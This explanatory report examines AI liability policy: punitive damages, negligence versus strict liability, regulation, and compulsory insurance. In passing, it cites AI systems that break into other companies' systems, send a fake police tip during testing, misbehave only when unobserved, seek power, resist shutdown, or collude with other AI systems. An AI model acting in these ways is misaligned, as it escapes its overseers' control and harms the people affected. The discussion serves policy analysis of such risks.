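| What Tamarack does | Fall in expected harm | Saving under the crude rule | Saving under Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminates dosing accidents | $0.5 million | $50.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Halves the risk of deception and of the disaster | $50.25 million | $25.25 million | $50.25 million |

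Under the crude rule, Tamarack does better by fixing the arithmetic. Weil's formula makes the company's saving equal to the harm it prevents, so the work on deception is worth a hundred times as much as fixing the arithmetic.

But the elasticities only shift punitive damages from one kind of accident to another. If deception were the only kind of accident, $E_P$ would equal $E_A$ however weak its link to the disaster was, and the ratio would always be 1. Dividing by $C_T$ still gives some protection. If Tamarack halved the chance of its only kind of accident without changing the chance of the disaster, the award would double to $20 billion and the expected punitive bill would stay at $100 million. The protection fails if Tamarack prevents every accident that could lead to a lawsuit, because there would be no case in which to award punitive damages for the disaster. Weil acknowledges this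 exception and calls developers eliminating the small accidents "a failure mode I'm worried about". A model that had learned to misbehave only when nobody could catch it would fit this exception.

### When no smaller accident comes first

The scheme also fails if smaller accidents are rare to begin with. In the example, an accident is 1,000 times as likely as the disaster, so a $10 billion award can stand in for a $10 trillion loss. Weil argues in "Your AI Breaks It?" that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks. If Tamarack's accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid.

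This limit also weakens the answer to the previous objection. If Tamarack can pay no more than about $10 billion, doubling the award to $20 billion would not make it pay more. Halving the chance of the accident would then halve Tamarack's expected punitive bill after all, even though the disaster would be just as likely.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested that models might be either harmless or good enough at causing harm to get away with it. Weil expects some in between. A system with a narrow goal, like the one running the drug trial, might not try to avoid being caught once it had its results. Another might try to take control of the computers it runs on and fail. Weil adds that developers will take precautions as long as they think an accident is likely enough, even if none happens. The OpenAI model that broke into other companies' systems during a test is some evidence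 that failures of this kind occur. But Weil admits to not knowing how many to expect for each disaster, and nobody else knows either. If there turn out to be good reasons to expect few, Weil would consider having a regulator approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

### Putting a number on the disaster

Even after a suitable accident, a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. If it put the chance of Tamarack's disaster at 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $100 billion. At 1 in a million they would be $1 billion.

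Weil would have experts build the estimate from specific ways the model could cause a disaster. For each one, they would use some tests to estimate the probability that the model is capable of it, and others to estimate the probability that a capable model would do it. If Tamarack's model had a 1 in 100 chance of being able to cause a $10 trillion disaster, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so if it could, the expected cost would be $100 million. The sum of these expected costs is a lower bound, because the experts may have missed some ways the model could cause a disaster. They would also consider general signs of danger, such as whether the model seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems.

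The estimate has to be the one a reasonable developer would have made when it trained or released the model. Organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, could use the accident to decide which routes to disaster to investigate, but they shouldn't rate a route as more probable just because the accident happened.

Weil defends leaving this to juries by pointing out that any policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury at least gets to see how the model failed. Seeing the failure helps less than it might seem, because the estimate has to reflect what the developer could have known beforehand, and the failure is relevant only as evidence of that.

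Weil also argues that juries needn't be accurate so long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. But mistakes about tiny probabilities don't cancel out neatly. If half of juries put the risk ten times too high and the other half ten times too low, the average award against Tamarack is $50.5 billion instead of $10 billion. If Tamarack can pay only $10 billion, plaintiffs collect $5.5 billion on average. Tamarack could therefore pay too much or too little, depending on how much money it has.

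Weil wants technical researchers to help with the formula. Applying it requires better tests of whether a model could and would cause a catastrophe, and tests after an accident of how much worse it could have been. It also requires estimates of the elasticities, such as how much the uninsurable risk falls when a developer spends $1 million to reduce the risk of one accident by 20%, and how that compares with spending the money on reducing the risk of other accidents. Filan thought that safety researchers might already be working on most of these problems, but perhaps not on the elasticities.

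If research produced a formula with inputs that juries could estimate easily, a legislature could write it into law. That would make Weil's scheme more like Hanson's. Weil doesn't think research can supply such a formula yet.

### What judges and legislatures could change

The requirement of malice or recklessness would rule out most of the awards Weil wants. Weil describes recklessness as doing something that "even a normal unreasonable person wouldn't have done". A developer that took all the standard precautions would rarely meet that description, even if it knew about a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. State judges could drop the requirement and count harm that a company risked but didn't cause. They could also treat an accident as foreseeable if accidents of its general type were, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how the model would fail.

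Weil thinks judges should make all these changes but doubts they will make the ones to punitive damages. Courts haven't adopted Polinsky and Shavell's account in more than 25 years. Some lawyers also think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and it makes little sense to express disapproval of a company that was careful. It would also be odd to change the rule for AI alone.

State legislatures could make the same changes by statute, and some parts of Weil's plan require legislation. Judges can't make developers carry insurance, for example. They also have to wait for a suitable case before announcing a rule, but the threat of punitive damages deters only developers that already expect it. Weil's paper suggests legislation to put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, so a trial participant with a $100,000 injury wouldn't necessarily keep the whole $20 million.

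Another statute would make awards for deaths include what the life was worth to the person who lost it. As the law stands, if everyone died quickly and painlessly, the damages would in theory be zero, though Weil doesn't expect a court that had accepted the rest of the proposal to apply this literally. But when legislatures change tort law, they nearly always make it harder to sue. Weil hopes liability will look moderate to lawmakers if they ever seriously consider a ban or a pause.

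### The constitutional limit

A state statute can't override the due process clause's limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a Utah driver whose insurer refused to settle claims over a fatal crash for the $50,000 policy limit and assured him that his assets were safe. He lost at trial, and the insurer at first refused to pay the part of the judgment above the limit. He and his wife sued the insurer, and Utah's highest court approved $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

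The Supreme Court reversed the award. It declined to set a firm maximum, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. When compensatory damages are substantial, it said, the limit might be as low as 1 to 1. Tamarack's award has a ratio of 100 to 1. If a court cut the ratio to 9 to 1, Tamarack would expect to pay $10 million in total for $101 million of expected harm. At 1 to 1, it would expect to pay $2 million.

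The Utah court had defended the award partly by arguing that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. That argument is close to Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, although Polinsky had joined a brief on the insurer's side. The Supreme Court found that the argument "had little to do with the actual harm sustained". The Court left room for higher ratios of punitive to compensatory damages where an especially bad act does little economic damage or where the injury is hard to detect, but a $100 million accident fits neither exception.

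A later case may be an even bigger obstacle. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, also a ratio of nearly 100 to 1. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the amount was excessive, but held, five to four, that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Jurors may consider the danger to others when they judge how badly the company behaved. But when a court compares the award with the harm the company could have caused, only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Almost none of the people Tamarack's $10 trillion disaster would hurt are part of the lawsuit.

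Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios, and that a statute might satisfy the Supreme Court by warning developers in advance. Fair notice is one of the Court's main reasons for limiting punitive damages. But in *Williams* the Court also objected that a company can't defend itself against claims by people who aren't in court, and that the jury would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly each was hurt. A statute that spelled out how to estimate the risk would reduce the guessing. The plaintiffs could also argue that they want to charge Tamarack for a risk it took, not to punish it for injuring strangers. The Court didn't directly reject that argument in *Williams*, but a judge who followed its definition of potential harm would probably find the argument hard to accept.

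## The case that liability alone will not deter risky releases

If the Supreme Court won't allow Weil's punitive damages, even strict liability would charge developers only for harm they have already done, and only up to what they own. Economists were asking when that is enough long before anyone worried about AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety regulation, under which a public authority sets requirements in advance and enforces them whether or not anyone gets hurt. In Shavell's analysis, the choice depends on four things:

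- whether the companies or the authority know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay in full for the harm it did
- whether it might never face a suit for that harm
- what each system costs to run.

Shavell concluded that governments were broadly sensible to leave the typical tort mainly to the courts and put direct limits on many serious hazards to health and the environment. The neighbour's carbon monoxide poisoning resembles the typical tort because there is one victim, she can identify the company, and Tamarack can pay the bill. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would be more like the hazards that governments regulate.

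### Who knows about the danger

The companies that train frontier models know more about them than any agency does. This favours liability on Shavell's first test, because a company that expects to pay for harm can act on what it knows, while a regulator has to write rules with less information. The knowledge gap is unusually wide in AI. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the big developers founded and largely staff many of the independent organisations that test models. Some of them probably still own shares in their old employers, and they can test a model only if its developer lets them.

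But a company can know more than the regulator and still not know enough. Scientists don't yet have a good understanding of some of the worst risks, such as a model evading human control. Ramakrishnan thinks learning about them may be the most urgent task in governing AI. The threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating these risks, because their own test results may help the people suing them.

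The same problem affects how a company releases a model. If Tamarack runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used it to attack a hospital. If Tamarack publishes the weights, it will have no logs of the attack, and the hospital may never prove which model the hacker used. The release that is easier to misuse is therefore also safer for Tamarack in court. Under negligence, a jury could blame the company for choosing it without a good reason. Ramakrishnan notes that strict liability has no such check. A regulator could require tests and records without knowing beforehand what they would reveal.

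The fourth test, cost, also favours liability, but not by much. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* shows that negligence is cheaper to enforce because courts examine a company's conduct only when harm has occurred, while regulators also have to check companies that never hurt anyone. That saves a great deal when there are millions of drivers, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Even at 30 major releases a year and $20 million per inspection, inspections would cost $600 million a year, which is small next to the possible damage.

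### Harm larger than the company

Suppose Tamarack has grown and is now worth $50 billion. Its next model has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, so society expects to lose

$$0.01 \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$10\text{ billion}$$

Tamarack can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is

$$0.01 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$0.5\text{ billion}$$

A precaution that removed the risk would be worth $10 billion to society, but Tamarack won't pay more than $500 million for it. If it cost $600 million, the company would leave it out, although the benefit is nearly 17 times the cost. A precaution that halved the damage without making the disaster less likely would be worth $5 billion to society but nothing to Tamarack, because the disaster would still bankrupt it.

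This is the judgment-proof problem, and strict liability may make it worse. Under strict liability, a company that causes a disaster goes bankrupt however careful it was. Under negligence, it might survive if it can persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that, under negligence, the company's lawyers could therefore truthfully tell managers that more testing might save the company from bankruptcy.

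Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes that differ in cost and in how much they reduce the risk. For each choice, the table adds the cost of the programme to the expected harm or damages. The negligence column assumes that courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care and never make mistakes.

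| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Cost to company, strict liability | Cost to company, negligence | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

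Under strict liability, the company picks the basic programme. Under negligence, it picks the advanced one, which halves the risk again. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, which is best for society. On these figures the incentive isn't large enough, because the company would spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million.

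Stricter courts wouldn't help. If they accepted only the comprehensive programme as reasonable care, the advanced programme would no longer protect the company from liability, and that programme's total cost would rise to $75 million. The company would go back to the basic programme and accept the risk of liability. A regulator that could tell the programmes apart and stop a release that lacked the right one could get the company to adopt the comprehensive programme, which neither liability rule can do.

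Liability can even make a company more reckless after its first disaster. Suppose Tamarack has already done $60 billion of harm and expects a court to make it pay in a few years. It could rush out another model that has a 50% chance of earning $30 billion and a 50% chance of doing another $100 billion of harm. If the release succeeds, Tamarack will have $80 billion, enough to pay the judgment and keep $20 billion. If it fails, Tamarack will go bankrupt, as it would have anyway. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and worries about it because developers are already racing each other. A negligence rule reduces the temptation somewhat, since Tamarack might still win the first case and wouldn't want the jury to hear that it had been reckless again.

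Weil's remedies for the judgment-proof problem are to charge developers early, through punitive damages for smaller accidents, and to make them carry insurance.

### Harm that doesn't lead to a lawsuit

A company also has less reason to be careful if its victims are unlikely to sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. A victim who finds out may still have to work out whether the decisive act was the developer's, the criminal's or that of a company that adapted the model.

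Judges tend to relax the rules on causation when the defendant has plainly been careless. Ramakrishnan cites a 1962 case in which a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and hadn't been seen for more than five hours. It was far from clear that a search would have saved the sailor, but the appeals court still made the defendant pay full damages. This leniency could help the hospital if it knows that the hacker used Tamarack's model and can show that Tamarack ignored warnings, but it doesn't help people who don't know whom to sue.

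Liability may also fail to deter harm that is spread thinly over many people. If a scam run by AI agents takes $30 each from ten million people, it does $300 million of damage, but no single victim has much reason to hire a lawyer. A class action can combine small claims if they are similar enough, but this is harder when the victims live under the laws of different states and countries. Some harm gives nobody a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when AI-generated lies distort an election, the damage doesn't translate easily into the physical injuries and property losses that tort law usually compensates. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

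Weil accepts the point about elections and adds a case where the causal chain is too long for liability. In the example, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. Meta's release contributed to the injury, but no court would make Meta pay. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open-weight releases directly.

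Liability may also fail to deter foreign governments and companies, since an American victim might win a judgment against a developer in China and never collect it. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's tort judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible. Liability would also be much less effective if governments took over AI development, although Weil points out that most regulation would be too. A developer could be liable for whatever a foreign government's hackers did with a stolen model and still be unable to keep them out, so Weil would accept some security rules, along with direct government help.

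### Late judgments and overconfident companies

Van der Merwe and colleagues say that several years, or even decades, often pass between the filing of a tort claim and a final judgment. A company racing its competitors may care little about a judgment that arrives so late. If Tamarack discounts future costs by 20% a year, it treats a $1 billion judgment eight years from now like a cost of about $230 million today. Its managers may discount the judgment even more heavily if they think coming second would put the company out of business long before the trial. One careless competitor can also weaken other companies' reasons to be careful.

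The law also develops slowly, because judges make new rules only when the right cases reach them, and the parties settle most viable claims first. By the time a court decides what reasonable care required of a 2026 model's developer, companies may be building something quite different. Still, they dislike years of litigation and may take precautions just to avoid it.

Liability also relies on companies to judge their own risks. Suppose five developers have each built a model that carries $50 million of expected harm, and releasing it would earn each of them $30 million. None of them should release. They estimate the harm at $20 million, $40 million, $50 million, $60 million and $80 million, which is correct on average. But the company with the $20 million estimate releases its model, because it expects to make $10 million after paying damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to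 the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The companies most eager to release may be those that most underestimate the danger, rather than those with the safest models. Founders who have staked their careers on a technology seem especially likely to make this mistake. Stricter liability doesn't correct it, since a company that badly underestimates a risk will also underestimate the damages.

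### The 2024 exchange in Lawfare

Van der Merwe and colleagues set out many of these objections in May 2024 in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security. They still wanted developers to face tort claims, because the United States hardly regulated frontier AI and lawsuits could fill the gap until it did, and support regulators after that. But they called tort's role "subsidiary" and said that anyone forced to choose between tort and regulation should probably choose regulation. Weil replied in August that liability should be the centrepiece, with other policies filling the gaps it leaves.

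Weil's main argument is that regulators don't know what to require. To write a good rule, an agency has to estimate how large a risk is, how much the rule would reduce it and what compliance would cost, but it understands the technology less well than the companies it regulates. Some rules will be too strict, others too lax, and a few might do harm. Weil contrasts AI with nuclear power. Engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so a regulator can require them to do it, but nobody knows how to make AI safe at every level of capability. Weil concludes that no rules could ensure safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability.

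Weil says that developers who expect to pay for harm will probably take obviously worthwhile precautions without being told. That holds for a company that can pay. Tamarack could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so it would still skip the $600 million precaution against one, even if every engineer in the industry knew that the precaution worked. A regulator that also knew this could require it. This part of Weil's argument therefore depends on solving the judgment-proof problem first.

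Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that companies know more than regulators. They list this among the reasons for keeping tort law, because a court can look at one case in detail after the harm, while an agency has to keep its rules up to date as the technology changes. They also think companies would find it harder to capture courts in 50 states than a single agency. But they still want rules that apply to every developer of sufficiently powerful models, whatever that developer thinks about its own risks. This is a good answer to the winner's curse, because the company with the $20 million estimate would have to take the same precautions as the others.

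Weil agrees that judges might take too long to establish the right rules and would have legislatures do it. Developers could then respond to the liability they expect before anyone wins a case. To restrain overconfident founders, Weil would make insurance compulsory, so that a more cautious company would have to agree to cover the risk. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy. Weil admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid". It is closer to regulation than the word "centrepiece" suggests, since the developer would need approval before release, though from an insurer or investors rather than an official.

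Weil points out that regulators would find the risk at least as hard to estimate as juries would. But a regulator doesn't need a precise estimate to require developers to look for dangers and let outsiders check the results. Ramakrishnan now argues for such requirements, with officials or independent experts making sure that companies investigate properly. These requirements wouldn't settle how much risk to allow, but whoever had to decide would have more information.

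In September 2024, a few months after the Lawfare article, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't arrived, and that the law should build on tort instead. Ramakrishnan withdrew that advice in the 2026 article because such capabilities "are now emerging". The article also suggests that legislatures could make liability work better by adding extra damages when a developer fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm it has done. They could also make directors pay personally if their company causes a catastrophe without having hired independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that these changes would be enough.

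### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration favored liability in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, replied in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the same month that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Both men argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

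Weil's case for liability depends on changing the law to include strict liability, punitive damages without proof of malice, and compulsory insurance. Existing law offers mostly negligence claims, and Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Relying on existing law does nothing to solve the judgment-proof problem or help victims who can't trace their injuries. Some members of Congress want to strengthen liability instead. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, and one drafted by Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

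The administration hasn't relied entirely on private lawsuits either. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It didn't state a penalty for refusing, but an order to report incidents whether or not anyone has sued is much closer to regulation than to tort.

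Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on something much more like ordinary safety regulation. In mid-September, before the text was public, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would cover only the most advanced models. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

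"Duty of care" comes from negligence law, but the neighbour can enforce Tamarack's duty only after she has been hurt. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. The secretary could do this before any accident, and it wouldn't matter that Tamarack had only $50 billion to lose. The government would still need tests good enough to show which releases to block, so Weil's objection about knowledge applies to this draft too.

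An approval process doesn't have to replace product liability, although Sacks's post assumes it would. Courts normally treat breaking a safety regulation as strong evidence of negligence, while following one helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production all combine regulation with liability. Shavell's 1984 economics paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither regulation nor liability works perfectly alone, because regulators lack information and some injurers can't pay or never get sued, and that using both is generally better.

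Suppose a regulator requires every frontier developer to spend $100 million on safety, and that this is about right for the average model. A developer whose model is unusually dangerous should spend more. The regulator may not know about the extra danger, but the developer might, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to do so. Another developer has so little money that the threat of damages doesn't deter it. Without the rule it might spend $10 million, but the rule makes it spend $100 million.

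Some economists would let regulation replace liability in certain cases. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes, and that the resulting uncertainty discourages useful activity by companies. They conclude that a company that meets safety standards should sometimes be immune from tort claims and sometimes only pay lower damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of such immunity for AI developers. A company that can't be sued once it meets the standard has little reason to exceed it, and AI standards are still at an early stage.

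Stan reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Its effect on liability would depend on how broad the override is, because most American tort law is state law. A narrow override would leave the neighbour free to sue Tamarack, but one that included tort claims would remove much of the liability that Bessent and Sacks say they want to rely on.

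## Whether insurance can make up for what developers cannot pay

Weil's other remedy for developers that can't pay is compulsory liability insurance, with a minimum that rises as their models become more dangerous. If tests showed that Tamarack's next model could plan an attack on a power grid, the company would have to buy much more cover before deploying it. Because the insurer might have to pay the claims, it would have its own reason to ask how dangerous the model was. An official would still have to decide which tests count and how much cover each result requires.

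Suppose a small rival of Tamarack's is worth $1 billion, and its model has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the rival's own expected loss is only $10 million. Halving the risk would cost the rival $20 million a year but save it only $5 million, so it leaves the risk as it is.

Suppose the law requires the rival to carry $10 billion of insurance, and an insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The premium is $100 million a year, or $50 million if the rival takes the precaution. The rival therefore takes it, because spending $20 million on the precaution saves $50 million in premiums.

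This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium for it. If the insurer charges $100 million either way, the rival gains nothing by preventing harm. It would turn down even a $3 million precaution that halved the risk, though it would have taken that precaution when its own $1 billion was at stake. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss.

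### How insurers reduce risk, and how they add to it

Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving the first part of any loss to the customer, inspecting the customer's operations, demanding particular precautions, or refusing cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 article by Cristian Trout, collects examples. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research.) Many cyber insurers won't cover a company unless it requires staff to give a second proof of identity when they log in. American drivers who let an insurer track their driving in the hope of a discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. Car insurers also developed crash tests long before the federal government did.

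But an insurer loses money on claims, which it can reduce without reducing accidents. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help clients conceal damaging information after a breach, and that insurers covering discrimination suits mostly coach employers on how not to be sued. In negligence cases, courts usually compare a company's care with its industry's usual practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep standards low. Strict liability leaves lawyers less to argue about, which is why Trout thinks it works better with insurance.

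Competition can also weaken insurers' efforts to make AI safer. If one insurer pays for research that makes Tamarack safer, another can offer Tamarack a cheaper policy the next year. In a new market, insurers may also underprice cover to win customers and see what claims come in.

### When insurance has worked

Trout's test has two steps. The first is to identify why companies are careless when they have no insurance, since an insurer can improve matters only if its incentives are better than theirs. The companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, racing each other, or overconfident. The second step is to judge whether the insurer will reduce risk enough to outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Insurers tend to do more to reduce risk when they have a few large customers and when a single claim could seriously hurt them. Specialists do better than general insurers, and most of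 the best-known successes have come from mutuals, which their customers own.

Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. For small, frequent pollution, insurance has at best helped a little and has sometimes made companies more careless. For rare, expensive accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, it appears to have reduced harm.

Trout also looks at whether insurers have charged enough for four kinds of catastrophe:

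- **Terrorism.** Before September 2001, US commercial policies typically included it at no extra cost. The attacks then cost insurers $32.5 billion, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago saw its price per dollar of cover rise more than 275-fold.
- **Pandemics.** Life insurers, who already planned for epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered interrupted business had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.
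- **Cyberattacks.** The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32% of their premiums. Their policies exclude or tightly limit many of the worst scenarios, which flatters the record.
- **Nuclear accidents.** A 1981 study worked out from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had said once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth.

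Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they anticipate, even with little data, but that dangers nobody has anticipated can ruin them. AI probably poses both kinds. But these four cases mostly show whether insurers charged enough, and a premium can be high enough to cover claims without making anyone more careful.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The main precedent for compulsory insurance against catastrophe is the US nuclear industry. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and caps their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists the current amounts.

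| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | A pool of insurers | $500 million |
| Charge after the accident, up to $158 million a reactor | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on that charge | The same owners | about $0.8 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The reactor owners take on all liability to the public, so nobody has to work out whether a supplier was to blame. They must also waive most of their legal defences after a severe release. In return, their liability stops at the cap. The industry can pay the second layer over time, because each owner owes at most $24.7 million a year per reactor.

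Supporters say the act gets money to victims quickly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who left their homes during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No US accident has used up the first layer, so nobody knows how well the rest would work.

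Critics call the cap a subsidy because it protects the industry from the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, since three reactors would each trigger the second layer. Congress or the victims would have to cover the remaining damage, more than $42 billion.

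The act's effect on safety is harder to judge. The accident at Three Mile Island happened even though the plant had liability insurance from a specialist insurer. Since 1975, every reactor owner had also been liable for part of the cost of the others' accidents, but the owners didn't start policing each other until after Three Mile Island. They then set up an institute to inspect plants and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually good case of an industry regulating itself. But the government could revoke a plant's licence throughout, so the insurers don't deserve all the credit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also lists the mutual as the provider of insurance for cleaning up the owners' own sites, while a separate pool insures harm to the public. This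 makes the mutual an imperfect model for AI, because plant owners have more reason to protect their own reactors than AI developers have to protect strangers.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage the building of nuclear reactors, and its cap on liability helped to get them built. A similar law for AI may therefore not slow development, as some people hope insurance will, and it would cap developers' liability for the disasters that worry people most.

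### Trout's proposal for frontier AI

Trout expected the main reason for making developers insure to be that they couldn't pay claims themselves, and was surprised to find otherwise. No company seems able to buy more than about $20 billion of cover, so Trout asked which developers a $20 billion claim would bankrupt. It wouldn't bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each of which had net assets in the hundreds of billions. In 2025 it might have bankrupted several start-ups, possibly including OpenAI. Insurance would therefore add little to what the richest developers can pay. The argument for making them insure is that an insurer might judge the risk more soberly than founders who are racing each other.

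*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. Under the worse one, many developers and deployers would each have to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents. Insurers would compete for the business, do little research and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would buy their policies from captives, which are insurers they own. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives, and paying premiums to their own subsidiaries would give them no new reason to be careful.

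Under the better scheme, only the few developers at the frontier must carry insurance, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover, with no exclusion for attacks on infrastructure or for biological weapons, and couldn't get it from an insurer it owns. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit per year. A nuclear site pays about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or roughly 0.2%. Trout expects nobody to sell AI cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers didn't.

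A mutual of this kind would be fragile. If five developers each paid a premium of 10% for $2 billion of cover, they would contribute $1 billion a year in total, and one full claim would use up two years of premiums. The mutual's owners would also be the overconfident founders whose judgment the insurer is supposed to correct. Trout would require the insurer to have a high rating for financial strength, and hopes the owners would restrain one another because a disaster at one company would damage them all.

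Advocates also disagree about what should happen when no insurer will cover a model. Weil thinks a developer that can neither get insurance nor raise enough capital shouldn't deploy the model. Trout thinks that stopping AI development for lack of cover would be a "pyrrhic victory", and wants the joint pool to prevent it. A pool that has to offer cover can still charge a high price and set conditions, but it gives up most of its power to refuse.

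The hardest objection the article addresses comes from the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers could tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one. They expect premiums to depend on easily checked facts, such as how much business a company does and in which sectors. Trout replies that even crude premiums discourage dangerous activity. The small rival in the earlier example would withdraw a model that earned it $80 million a year if the premium was $100 million. But if the model earned $200 million, the rival would keep selling it and have no reason to make it safer.

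### The market in 2025 and 2026

When Trout wrote, brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far. General liability insurance might cover an injury, and errors and omissions insurance might cover a customer's loss from bad advice or faulty code. Few policies mentioned AI. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, but *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that policies that don't mention AI could still lead to disputed claims.

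Insurers have since been removing coverage for AI from these policies. In July 2026 they appeared to be preparing to do so on a larger scale, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that by November exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most customers hadn't checked their policies.

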